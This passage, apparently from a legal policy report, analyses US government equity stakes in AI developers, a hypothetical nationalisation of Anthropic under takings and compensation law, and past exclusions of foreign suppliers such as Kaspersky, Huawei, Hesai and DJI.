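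NOTUS's sources reasonably thought the legal mechanism could be an obstacle. OpenAI has no large unpaid grant to convert into shares, so the shares would be a gift, and an agency needs a statute to accept one. The Treasury's gift law lets it take shares only if it sells them and uses the money to pay down the national debt, which would defeat the purpose of a permanent fund. The Commerce Department may accept and hold gifts that help its own work, and officials could try to accept the shares on that basis. The president could perhaps acquire the shares without Congress, but he could not send households a dividend from them, because the Constitution forbids paying money out of the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it.

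Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund would receive half of each company's stock. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress and confirmed by the Senate, would use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office.

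Such a law would face a constitutional challenge. Congress must divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, and a tax on owning property is direct. Thomson Reuters describes the bill as a tax on systemically important AI activity, which helps its case because the rule doesn't apply to taxes on activities. Owners would also argue that the law is a taking of their property. Courts rarely accept that argument against a tax, but they have never considered a tax that takes half of a company's shares.

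In an interview with *TIME* on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI developers. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company.

By early December 2026 the government had announced no stake in either company, but it held stakes in 41 others, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The next could be Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. Trump has said that he considered a stake but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. The Business Times points out that Nvidia, unlike Intel, has no comparable grants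 that the government could convert into shares.

Congress has not passed Sanders's bill, which will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both houses, and some have already asked for documents about the government's holdings in mining companies. But Trump could veto any bill they passed. A more modest change is closer to becoming law. According to Press, the Senate's version of the 2027 defence act would give the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital the power to buy equity. It would also cap the amounts, limit the industries and stop the use of the Industrial Base Fund. If this version were enacted, the Pentagon would have a clear legal basis for some stakes but find it harder to claim one for the rest.

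### The argument over public ownership

Supporters of public ownership want a share of the money or control of the technology, and often both. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity, so its wealth should benefit everyone. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wants 50 per cent and dismisses smaller offers as "tip money". Altman and Trump want to share the gains too, but they also expect a public stake to make AI more popular, with Trump saying that people are "going to like it better".

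Government stakes in AI developers could be worth a lot but would be hard to turn into income. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Sanders estimates that his fund would hold $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to The Center Square. Those payments would total about $340 billion a year, or roughly 5 per cent of the fund. AI developers do not pay dividends on that scale, and most were still losing money in June, when Fortune (2026) called a stake in them "a bailout in a blazer". The fund would have to sell shares to make the payments, which would reduce its voting power.

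A shareholding also gives the government a financial reason to regulate the company less strictly. Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, warns that officials might become less willing to enforce safety rules that would reduce the value of the government's investment. This is a strong objection to a small stake like the one OpenAI reportedly offered, unless special rights came with it.

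Voting shares or a golden share would deal with that problem better. A golden share could let the government veto the sale of a developer's weights abroad, for example, without giving it any of the developer's profits. It would also give politicians control of the veto, as the US Steel charter does by naming Trump. Sanders's commission is meant to be independent, but in 2026 the Supreme Court allowed the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies, so a future president could probably replace its members.

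The Cato Institute's main worry is political favouritism, and its Tad DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Trump's own holding of tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares adds to the concern. The White House says outside firms manage his investments independently.

Analysts quoted by The Center Square say that Sanders's bill would put American developers at a disadvantage and push work abroad. That is plausible for a tax of half a company's stock, because founders could start their next company in another country. It is less convincing for a 5 per cent stake, since Intel gave up a larger one and its shares later soared. The effect on investment and research would depend mostly on how often officials interfered, as they did when US Steel had to keep running a plant that its managers wanted to idle.

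Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading developers. On 16 September Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said of government ownership, "I hope not", and argued that the state should stay out of running AI companies, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He also said that a few AI executives should not hold too much power, but he would rather enforce existing laws than have the government own the companies. This is consistent with his threat to use export controls, because officials who can stop a company from selling its models have less need to own its shares, and by not owning them they avoid responsibility for its losses.

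## A worked example: taking over a frontier AI developer

A president would need a new act of Congress to take ownership of an AI developer without its consent. The closest so far is a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, which according to The Cairo Review mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. Suppose that in 2027 Congress goes much further and lets the government take over any American developer whose models the president finds essential to national defence. Suppose also that the president applies the act to Anthropic, whose shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026 and so have a public price.

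### Why the owners could sue for money but probably not stop it

The act would put the president in the strongest of Justice Jackson's three categories, and Anthropic could not repeat the steelmakers' argument. It could argue that the act was a bill of attainder, but an act that covered every developer of a certain kind and paid the owners would not look much like a punishment.

Anthropic could also argue that the taking was not for "public use", which the Constitution requires, but that argument rarely succeeds. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that let regulators use one pesticide maker's test data to approve its rivals' products. The Court accepted this as a public use because Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and get products to market sooner. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably take Anthropic's models and give them to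 a defence contractor, or even to a competitor.

The *Monsanto* ruling also made it harder to stop a taking in court. A district judge had blocked the pesticide law, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision because the company could claim compensation afterwards under the Tucker Act, which lets owners sue the United States for money. The steelmakers, by contrast, won an order returning their mills because no statute authorised the seizure. Where a statute does authorise a taking and the owner can claim compensation, a court will ordinarily award the compensation rather than stop the taking.

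Payment can take years. In November 1942 the Army asked a court for the use of a laundry in Omaha and had possession within a day. A jury set the compensation in March 1946, and in June 1949 the Supreme Court sent part of the claim back to be reconsidered. Interest accrues until the government pays, and at 4 per cent on a debt of $1.5 trillion it would come to $60 billion a year.

An act that gave the developer no way to obtain compensation would be at risk of being struck down. Musser explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) that a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law forcing tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, partly because the state offered them no compensation. He suggests requiring arbitration as a first step, an approach the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto*.

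Musser also notes that the government sometimes owes nothing for what it takes in an emergency. The best-known example is *United States v. Caltex* (1952), in which the Army had blown up oil depots in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The Army paid for the fuel it used but not for the depots it destroyed. By analogy, a government might owe nothing if it deleted a dangerous model in a crisis, but it would have to pay if it kept the model for its own use.

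### What the state would take

The government could take Anthropic's shares or its assets. Taking the shares would give the state the whole company, with its staff, leases and customers, but also its debts. The German market report *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at about $895 billion. Taking only the assets would leave those commitments with the old company, but the state would have the models without agreed access to the computers that run them.

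The developer's assets fall under different laws. Musser argues that model weights can be trade secrets but probably nothing else. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical training process produces the weights. A patent requires an invention specific enough to define, whereas most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how.

In *Monsanto*, the Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution. The company had spent more than $23.6 million on its test data, and the Court held that the government would owe compensation if it broke a promise to keep such data secret. But it found no taking of data that Monsanto had submitted after 1978, when the law explicitly allowed officials to share it. A company that knowingly accepts such terms in return for permission to sell its product has no claim to compensation when officials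 follow them.

Congress could use that part of the ruling to pay much less. It could require a licence for frontier models and make developers deposit their safety tests, or even their weights, to get one. Musser says scholars disagree about how far the government may go in making companies give up property for a licence. In the 2015 case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court described *Monsanto* as a case about safety information on hazardous substances. That description would fit a demand for an AI developer's safety tests, but a demand for its weights would be more like the demand for the growers' raisins, because the weights are the product.

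Patents and copyrights have their own rule, section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code. The government may use any patented invention or copyrighted work without permission, and so may a contractor working for it with its consent. The owner can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims, and a judge cannot order the government or its contractor to stop. Large companies pay their own lawyers in these patent claims, and the section does not cover claims that arise abroad.

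Section 1498 is already law, and the government could use it without taking over a company. It would let officials run Anthropic's human-written code or use a rival's patented training method without a licence. It would not get them the code or the weights, because it does not require anyone to hand over files. Code written by an AI system may have no copyright, since the US Copyright Office refuses to protect AI output.

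After the anthrax letters of 2001, the Bush administration threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer responded by cutting its price to the government by almost half.

### How a court would set the price

The main rules on compensation come from the Omaha laundry case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). Justice Frankfurter wrote that compensation covers only value that could pass from one owner to another, and that the best measure of that value is what a willing buyer would have paid. A court therefore looks at the owner's loss and ignores the taker's gain.

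This rule excludes two things that people on either side of a takeover might care about most. Anthropic could not charge for Claude's military value, even if the Pentagon thought the model was worth a trillion dollars to national security. The rule also excludes the founders' wish to control how Claude is used, because Frankfurter treated an owner's special attachment to property as a loss that citizens have to bear. The share classes that let the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control Anthropic carry no claim on profits, so the government could argue that it owed almost nothing for them. Their holders would reply that buyers regularly pay for voting rights.

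The harder question in Omaha was whether the government owed the laundry company for lost customers. The Army used the laundry for soldiers' washing and kept most of its 180 workers, with one of the owners as manager. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving the public for more than three years and said it had lost its customers. The trial judge told the jury to ignore the loss of business, and the jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent and $45,776.03 for extra wear on the machinery.

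The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the judge was wrong. When the government takes a building for good, the owner can usually move the business and keep its customers, so the government pays only for the building. But the laundry could only wait to get its plant back. The Court also confirmed that a government that takes over a business to keep running it must pay for its going-concern value, meaning what a buyer would pay for an established business beyond the price of its physical assets. The dissenters objected that the Army had never used the customer list and should not have to pay for it.

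That disagreement would matter if the state took Claude for military use and closed it to the public. On the majority's view, the state would still have to pay the owners for customers it did not want. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, so nearly all of it comes from private customers.

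If the state ran the company only temporarily, a court would also have to decide who bears its losses from that period. From May to October 1943, the US government held most of the country's coal mines to prevent a strike and made their managers act as its agents. Pewee Coal, one of the mine operators, lost $36,128.96 in that time. The Court of Claims awarded Pewee $2,241.26, the part of the loss it attributed to government operation, which came mainly from a wage increase under a War Labor Board decision.

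In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award by five votes to four, but the five disagreed on why. Justice Black and three others reasoned that whoever takes over a business becomes its proprietor and bears its losses, even if the owner would have lost more. Justice Reed, who cast the fifth vote, thought the government should pay only for losses it had caused. Lower courts normally follow the narrowest reasoning that supports a divided decision, so Reed's view is the safer guide.

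The difference could be worth billions to a developer that is losing money. Anthropic had a net loss of almost $42 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026), but more than $34 billion of that came from a change in the accounting value of its liabilities. The operating loss was a little over $8 billion. If the state had held the company that year, it would have owed the $8 billion on Black's view. On Reed's view, it would have owed only the losses its own decisions added, for example by giving paying customers' computing capacity to the Pentagon.

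### The sum

Anthropic's shares closed at $126.00 on 4 December 2026. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* values the company at about $1.66 trillion at that price, while *Anthropic Aktie*, from the same website, gives $1.72 trillion. The calculations below use the lower figure.

Buying every existing share would not give the government full ownership, because employees also hold options and restricted stock. At the offering price of $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion without the options and restricted stock and $1.5 trillion with them, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At $126 a share, the larger figure would be about $2.3 trillion, or somewhat less after subtracting what employees must pay to exercise their options.

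For comparison, the US national defence budget for 2026 was about $1 trillion, including extra money that Congress approved in 2025. President Trump has called for $1.5 trillion for 2027.

| What the state takes | Price at $126 a share | Share of a $1 trillion defence budget | Price if the shares first fall 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All issued shares | $1.66 trillion | 166 per cent | $1.16 trillion |
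| All issued shares, options and restricted stock | About $2.3 trillion | 230 per cent | About $1.6 trillion |
| 51 per cent of issued shares | $847 billion | 85 per cent | $593 billion |
| Possession for a year, at 6 per cent of market value | $100 billion | 10 per cent | $70 billion |

A government that took full ownership of Anthropic would also have to pay for a good deal of cash held by the company. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion from its public offering and a private placement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), and the government would acquire whatever remained unspent.

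The owners might ask for more than the market price, since a buyer who wants control of a company usually pays extra. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders would have a weak claim to this premium, because their shares never carried control. The government could argue that the market price is too high, because only about 1.2 billion shares, roughly 9 per cent of the total, trade freely, and nobody knows whether the rest would sell for $126 each. A court would probably still start from the market price, because the alternatives are guesswork.

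The 51 per cent option would cost more than it appears to, because the special shares held by the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would still control the company. The act would have to take or cancel those as well.

The remaining shareholders could then claim for any fall in the value of their shares. When the government takes part of a piece of land, it normally also pays for any fall in the value of the rest. Nobody knows whether a court would apply that rule to shares. If it did, and state control cut the value of the other 49 per cent by a fifth, the government would owe about $163 billion more. Minority shareholders could also sue if the government ran the company in ways that hurt them.

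A year's possession is much harder to price. *Kimball Laundry* sets the payment at the rent the owner could have got, but nobody rents out AI developers. One method is to treat the rent as a return on the company's value. Before the war, the laundry earned about 6 per cent a year on the owners' valuation of its plant, and 6 per cent of $1.66 trillion is $100 billion. That is more than Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October. No tenant would pay that much for a single year, because most of the share price reflects profits that investors expect much later.

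The other method estimates what the tenant could earn during the year. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so on its reported results that could be close to nothing. The Court said in *Kimball Laundry* that even a business losing money may have customers worth paying for, and that its gross income can help to measure their value. But the owner has to prove that value with solid evidence. A court would probably award well below $100 billion, which makes possession by far the cheapest option for the state.

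It could also be the worst option for the owners. The laundry asked for the difference between its property's value when the Army arrived and when it left, and the Court refused. If Anthropic came back after a year with an outdated model and half its former value, its owners could not simply claim the lost $830 billion. They would have to argue that letting the research lapse was like damaging the machinery beyond ordinary wear and tear, an argument no court has considered. If the state kept a copy of the weights after returning the company, the owners could bring a separate claim for their trade secrets.

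### If the threat has already lowered the price

Officials could talk about nationalisation for months before Congress acted, and investors might sell. If the shares fell 30 per cent and the government paid the lower price, it would save about $500 billion on the issued shares alone.

In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court held that compensation must ignore any fall in value caused by the coming taking, once the government was committed to it. Anthropic's owners would therefore ask for the price before the threat of nationalisation. But the government is hardly committed when a minister gives an interview or a senator files a bill, so compensation might still reflect an early fall. The owners would also have to show that the threat caused the fall, and AI shares move a great deal for other reasons. Anthropic's shares dropped to $73.85 on 25 November,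 according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. At that price the company was worth about $970 billion, nearly $700 billion less than nine days later, and nobody had threatened to nationalise it.

People who sold in a panic would get nothing from a later award, because the government pays whoever owns the property on the day of the taking. If investors trusted the courts to award the price from before the panic, they would have little reason to sell, so a sharp fall in the price would suggest that they doubted the courts would do so.

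jhallard expects government pressure to hurt valuations well before any seizure, with political risk making it harder for a developer to raise money and pay for its computers. So far the evidence points the other way. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion by June, as Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) report in *Anthropic confidentially files to go public*, although the Pentagon blacklisted the company in between. That is a weak test of jhallard's claim, since the government was threatening Anthropic's sales and not its ownership, and sales of Claude were growing extremely fast. A credible bill to take the shares at a price set by Congress might affect investors very differently.

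### What the state could do with it

The government would own the weights, so it could run Claude wherever it had enough computers, retrain it without Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and license it to other companies. But to sell Claude to the public or build its successor, the government would need people and suppliers that it could not obtain through the act.

The staff would be free to leave, and buying the company might encourage them to, because the purchase would turn their shares into cash. jhallard expects the first damage to come before anyone resigns, as people stop working late, write more memos to protect themselves and take twice as long on work they object to. The first to leave would probably be senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Hiring replacements might not work. jhallard notes that Meta offered some researchers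 tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up with the leading American developers by early 2026.

The largest payments would go to Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, which are Anthropic's biggest shareholders. Both also rent computers to Anthropic, and Google's models are among Claude's main rivals. The government would therefore be paying Google while relying on it for computing capacity, and Google could use the money to hire Anthropic's staff. Congress could order the cloud companies to keep serving Anthropic, but it would have to pay them for that too.

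Anthropic's foreign offices and customers are subject to other countries' laws. If the US government took the parent's shares, it would also get the foreign subsidiaries, but foreign governments could review the change of ownership, restrict what data goes to a company owned by the US government, or stop buying from it. Foreign courts are also generally reluctant to enforce another state's seizure of property located in their own country. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), thought even the export restrictions of June 2026 might send foreign customers to suppliers in their own countries. The Cairo Review adds that each new American intervention makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive. The US government could pay for Anthropic's customers under *Kimball Laundry* and then lose many of them.

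State ownership could also change what Claude may refuse to say. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the passenger railway Amtrak is part of the government for free speech purposes, because Congress created it and the government has permanent power to appoint most of its board. A private developer can let its model decline to argue for a political position. If a court treated a nationalised Anthropic like Amtrak, users could sue over refusals that favoured one side. The government would argue that Claude's words are the government's own speech, and no court has ruled on that.

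Finally, models become outdated. jhallard thinks that within a year, a system the government obtained today would risk being worse than what skilled hobbyists can run on their own machines. The state would have to keep training new models, which means retaining the staff and computers and continuing to fund the work. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026.

### The case that it would work

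Supporters of a takeover can point out that a model's weights run without the people who made them, as the Pentagon's copies of Claude already did. Many military uses need a reliable system more than the newest one, as jhallard accepts. Even if every researcher left on the first day, the government would still have one of the best models in the world and could use it for translation, analysis and software for years.

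They can also point to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb under Army control. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and attracted many of the world's best physicists, though several distrusted the military. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works for a fee of one dollar. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but almost no one else resigned on principle. If a rival state seemed close to a decisive lead in AI, many researchers might join a state project as those physicists did, and the project could offer them more chips than any single company has.

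The Manhattan Project's physicists chose to join a project they believed in, during a war most of them thought had to be won. Staff at a nationalised AI developer would not have made that choice, because the state would have bought the company they already worked for. The physicists also had nowhere else to do the work, whereas a researcher who left a nationalised Anthropic could join OpenAI or Google within days. To prevent this, the state would have to take over those rivals too. OpenAI's latest target valuation was $1.25 trillion, which would bring the bill for Anthropic and OpenAI to about $2.9 trillion, and Google's AI business has no separate price. The physicists were also working towards a fixed goal, a working bomb, while a nationalised developer would have to keep improving its models because a leading model is ordinary a year later.

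China's behaviour supports the reply. Beijing has far more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones. Yet The Cairo Review finds that Beijing steers its leading AI developers and mostly leaves them in private hands, because a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

If the government only wanted to use one good model for a few years, the comparison with the Manhattan Project would be stronger, but a licence to run the current version would give it most of what it wanted at a small fraction of $1.66 trillion. A takeover makes more sense if the government wants to decide what the developer builds next, and for that it needs the staff.

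That may change if AI systems come to do most of the research. jhallard suggests that a government willing to wait for that could gain control of a developer without wrecking it. But waiting can make the takeover more expensive. In February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, the company was worth less than a quarter of its December price.

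## How foreign suppliers have been shut out: Kaspersky, Huawei, Hesai and DJI

Excluding a supplier costs the government far less than buying it, because a company that loses sales to a procurement ban seldom has a claim to compensation. Congress and the White House created most of the current tools for excluding suppliers between 2017 and 2021, with Russian and Chinese companies in mind. Several of those companies sued, and they lost more often than they won. If officials tried to exclude an American AI developer, it would have to argue from the same rulings.

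### Kaspersky and federal computers

Kaspersky Lab, based in Moscow, sells antivirus software worldwide. The software needs access to almost everything on a computer, and Russian law lets the intelligence services demand a company's help. American officials therefore worried that Russia could get into federal computers through Kaspersky even if the company did not want to cooperate. At a Senate hearing in 2017, a senator asked six heads of intelligence agencies whether they would run Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no.

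In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ordered most federal agencies to start removing Kaspersky's products within 90 days. She relied on a law that lets the department issue binding directives to protect federal systems from known or reasonably suspected threats. Kaspersky had about two months to respond before the order became final in December. A few days later President Trump signed the annual defence act. Section 1634 of that act bars the whole federal government from using anything Kaspersky develops or provides, starting 1 October 2018.

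Kaspersky sued over both measures and lost both cases in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the court did not decide whether the department's order was lawful. The act covered more products and more agencies than the order, so cancelling the order would not have helped Kaspersky, and federal courts cannot hear a case in which winning would change nothing. An excluded company can therefore have a good claim under the Administrative Procedure Act and lose it when Congress enacts the same exclusion. It can then only challenge the act itself as unconstitutional.

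### Had Congress punished the company?

Kaspersky argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder. In England these were acts of Parliament that sentenced named people to death without a trial. The US Constitution bans them, and American courts have extended the ban to laws imposing lesser penalties, such as banishment, confiscation and exclusion from a profession. A law violates the ban only if it singles somebody out and punishes them. The government admitted that section 1634 singled out Kaspersky, so the court had to decide whether it punished the company.

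Courts give most weight to whether the burden reasonably serves some purpose other than punishment. The burden can be disproportionate, and it suggests punishment only if it is so excessive that nobody could believe the official purpose. Kaspersky said Congress could have set an end date for the ban, or let agencies keep the software if the company left Russia. It also suggested debarment, the usual way to exclude a contractor, which has procedural safeguards. But debarment blocks only new contracts, so agencies could have kept the software they already had. The judges thought that removing a security risk was an ordinary response to it, and that Congress could start with the most urgent threat without banning every similar company at once.

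The court also asked whether the ban resembled historical punishments. Kaspersky compared itself to three federal employees whose pay Congress cut off in 1943 because it suspected them of subversion. The court answered that disgrace harms people in a way it cannot harm a company, for which reputation is an asset with a money value. Congress also had not driven Kaspersky out of its profession, since every private customer could still buy from it. Judge David Tatel called the ban "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". Finally, the court asked whether Congress had meant to punish Kaspersky. The company could offer only a few remarks by one senator, and those were about security.

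The ruling gives an American AI developer more room to challenge a ban than Kaspersky had. The judges assumed, without deciding, that the rule protects companies at all, but said that Congress might one day brand a corporation severely enough to count as punishment. If Congress banned a developer after a quarrel over its policies, it could not point to a hostile foreign state to explain the ban, and speeches in the debate might show that it meant to punish. Even so, a ban limited to the government's own use would be hard to overturn, because the developer could still sell to everyone else.

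### The ban on private sales

Kaspersky kept its private American customers until 2024, when the Commerce Department banned it from selling to them. The department acted under an executive order that Trump had issued in 2019 using IEEPA, the emergency powers law. Commerce's supply-chain rules, which carry out the order, let it prohibit a deal in information or communications technology under certain conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) applied them as follows:

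- **A foreign adversary behind the supplier.** Somebody whom an adversary owns, controls, directs or has jurisdiction over must have designed, made or supplied the technology. Commerce's list of adversaries includes Russia and China.
- **A foreign interest in the property.** A Russian company held the rights to Kaspersky's software, and American customers used it under licence.
- **An undue or unacceptable risk.** Commerce found that Russia could use the software to read customers' data, install malicious code or hold back updates.

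The Commerce Department's case rested on what Russia could make Kaspersky do, and the department did not need to prove that Russia had used that power. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. It offered to change its American staffing and operations and proposed technical safeguards, but the department rejected these offers because engineers abroad, including in Russia, would still write the code.

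Commerce took almost three years to reach its decision after the Justice Department referred the matter in August 2021. It subpoenaed documents, met the company twice, and in October 2023 sent it a proposed decision with reasons. Kaspersky replied in person that December and in writing in January 2024. A company would struggle to challenge a decision like this as procedurally unfair, and Kaspersky's best chance would have been to dispute the findings.

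Under the ban, Kaspersky could not sell software in the United States and, from 29 September 2024, could not update existing copies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). People who kept using the software faced no penalty, but antivirus software without updates soon stops being useful. Commerce had never before used this power to ban a supplier. The earlier federal ban had lost Kaspersky one customer, the federal government. After the Commerce ban, International Trade Insights (2024) reported that the company would begin closing its American operations on 20 July because the business was no longer viable.

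To use this power against an American AI developer, officials would have to show that a foreign adversary controls or directs the company. A Chinese or Russian investor with real influence over it might be enough, but a disagreement with the Pentagon would not.

### Huawei and the contractors who use its equipment

In 2012 the House intelligence committee concluded that nobody could trust the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE to be free of foreign state influence. It made no explicit finding of wrongdoing. Six years later Congress put section 889 into the defence act for 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. United States of America* (2020) reproduces the text, which forbids federal agencies to:

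- buy equipment or services that rely on covered equipment as a substantial or essential component,
- sign or renew a contract with a company that itself uses such equipment,
- spend grant or loan money on it.

Section 889 covers equipment from Huawei and ZTE and, when it is used for security purposes, equipment from three Chinese makers of cameras and radios. The Defense Secretary can add other companies that he reasonably believes have ties to the Chinese government. The section exempts equipment that can neither route users' data nor make it visible, and services that only connect to a third party's network, such as roaming.

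The clause on contractors has by far the widest effect, because Congress used the government's purchasing power to change what thousands of private companies buy for themselves. A firm that sells office chairs to the Pentagon and runs its warehouse in Poland on Huawei switches must remove the switches or lose its federal business, even though they have nothing to do with the chairs. Under the procurement rules that carry out the clause, it applies whether or not the contractor uses the equipment for government work. An agency head could waive the clause once, for up to two years after it took effect, if the contractor listed all its covered equipment and planned its removal. The Director of National Intelligence can grant a waiver later.

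Huawei challenged section 889 in Texas, and Judge Amos Mazzant ruled against it in February 2020, largely on the reasoning of the Kaspersky case. The evidence of hostility was much stronger than in that case. One senator had said the fitting punishment for Huawei was "the death penalty", meaning that it should be put out of business in the United States. Mazzant thought such remarks did not show the intention of Congress as a whole, and noted that section 889 left Huawei free to deal with every American company and consumer.

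Like the D.C. Circuit, Mazzant compared the ban to a client taking its business elsewhere. The comparison fits the ban on government purchases but is a poor match for the clause on contractors, since a client who drops a brand does not normally make its other suppliers drop it too. He regarded any loss of private customers as an indirect effect, which earlier bill of attainder cases had not counted. His better argument relied on intelligence reports that Chinese hackers mostly targeted defence contractors and technology companies that serve the government. If attackers get in through contractors, the government has a good reason to care about contractors' own networks. He also said that the ban was not permanent, partly because Congress passes a new defence act every year. That is unconvincing, because section 889 has no end date and remains in force.

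Huawei's due process claim also failed. Mazzant saw federal contracts as a privilege and held that Congress needed only a rational reason for the restriction. Congress does not have to give a company notice or hear its side before passing a law about it, but an official who makes a finding about a particular company usually does. The Pentagon did not meet this requirement in its handling of other Chinese companies.

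### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021 requires the Defense Secretary to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The definition covers far more than arms makers. A company can qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor" if it knowingly receives Chinese government help through science programmes linked to military planning. In 2024 Congress widened the definition and required the Pentagon to give a reason for each company it names publicly. Congress also let the government show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the company.

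A listed company cannot win contracts from the Pentagon, and the departments of Homeland Security and Energy may not give it contracts or various kinds of funding. Private customers do not have to stop buying from it, but Congress wanted the list to deter them. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a challenge by a Chinese pharmaceutical services company, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia began by comparing the listing to a scarlet letter whose message is "keep away".

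Damage to reputation does not by itself trigger the right to due process. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected the due process claim of a man whom the police had named on a flyer of "active shoplifters", because the label had not also cost him a legal right. Five years earlier, a police chief in Wisconsin had posted notices in liquor shops forbidding them to serve a particular woman, and the Court had ruled that she was entitled to notice and a hearing. Lawyers call this rule "stigma-plus" because it requires both a damaging label and the loss of a legal right.

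In the D.C. Circuit, a company can meet the "plus" part of the stigma-plus test by showing that the government automatically excluded it from some category of public contracts, or that the government's label largely shut it out of its line of business.

### Hesai's victory

Hesai makes lidar sensors, which use light to measure distances and help cars detect their surroundings. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024. Hesai sued, and that October the Pentagon withdrew the listing and immediately issued a new one, partly on new grounds. The Pentagon did not show Hesai the evidence or ask for a response before either decision. A district judge let the listing stand, but on 18 August 2026 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon had denied the company due process.

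Nobody disputed the stigma, and the "plus" was the automatic loss of federal contracts and funding. The government argued that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted. The court held that Hesai did not need to, because it had lost the right to be considered for contracts like any other company. The judges did not decide whether the same would apply to a company that clearly had no interest in such contracts.

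Before the decision became final, the Pentagon should therefore have told Hesai that it meant to list the company, shown it the unclassified evidence, and let it reply at least in writing. The court had already required this for groups that the State Department designates as terrorist organisations, and it saw no reason to give Hesai, a maker of car parts, less protection.

The government argued that national security justified acting without advance notice. The court accepted that security can affect the procedure, for example by allowing officials to withhold classified material from the company, but said that officials need a specific reason to skip advance notice. The Pentagon suggested that a warning would let companies hide their ties to Beijing by moving assets or disguising their owners. It could not explain how this applied to Hesai, a publicly traded company that had already been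 on the list for months. The outcome might be different if a warning really would make the action ineffective, as with a supplier that could quickly plant or trigger malicious code.

The government also argued that a hearing would have made no difference. The court refused to guess, because Hesai had never had the chance to answer the evidence.

Hesai's win was limited. The judges left the 2024 listing in place while the Pentagon repeats the process, and they did not decide whether Hesai meets the definition. The Pentagon had also put Hesai on a new list in June 2026, so a ruling against the 2024 listing could not have taken the company off the current one.

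### Why DJI lost on the same point

Four days earlier, the same judge, Bradley Garcia, had written the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), which rejected a Chinese drone maker's due process claim. The Pentagon had listed DJI several times, never with advance notice. For the "plus" in its stigma-plus claim, DJI argued only that the label had largely shut it out of its business. Its lawyers mentioned that it could not contract with the Pentagon, but they did not argue that this exclusion was the plus.

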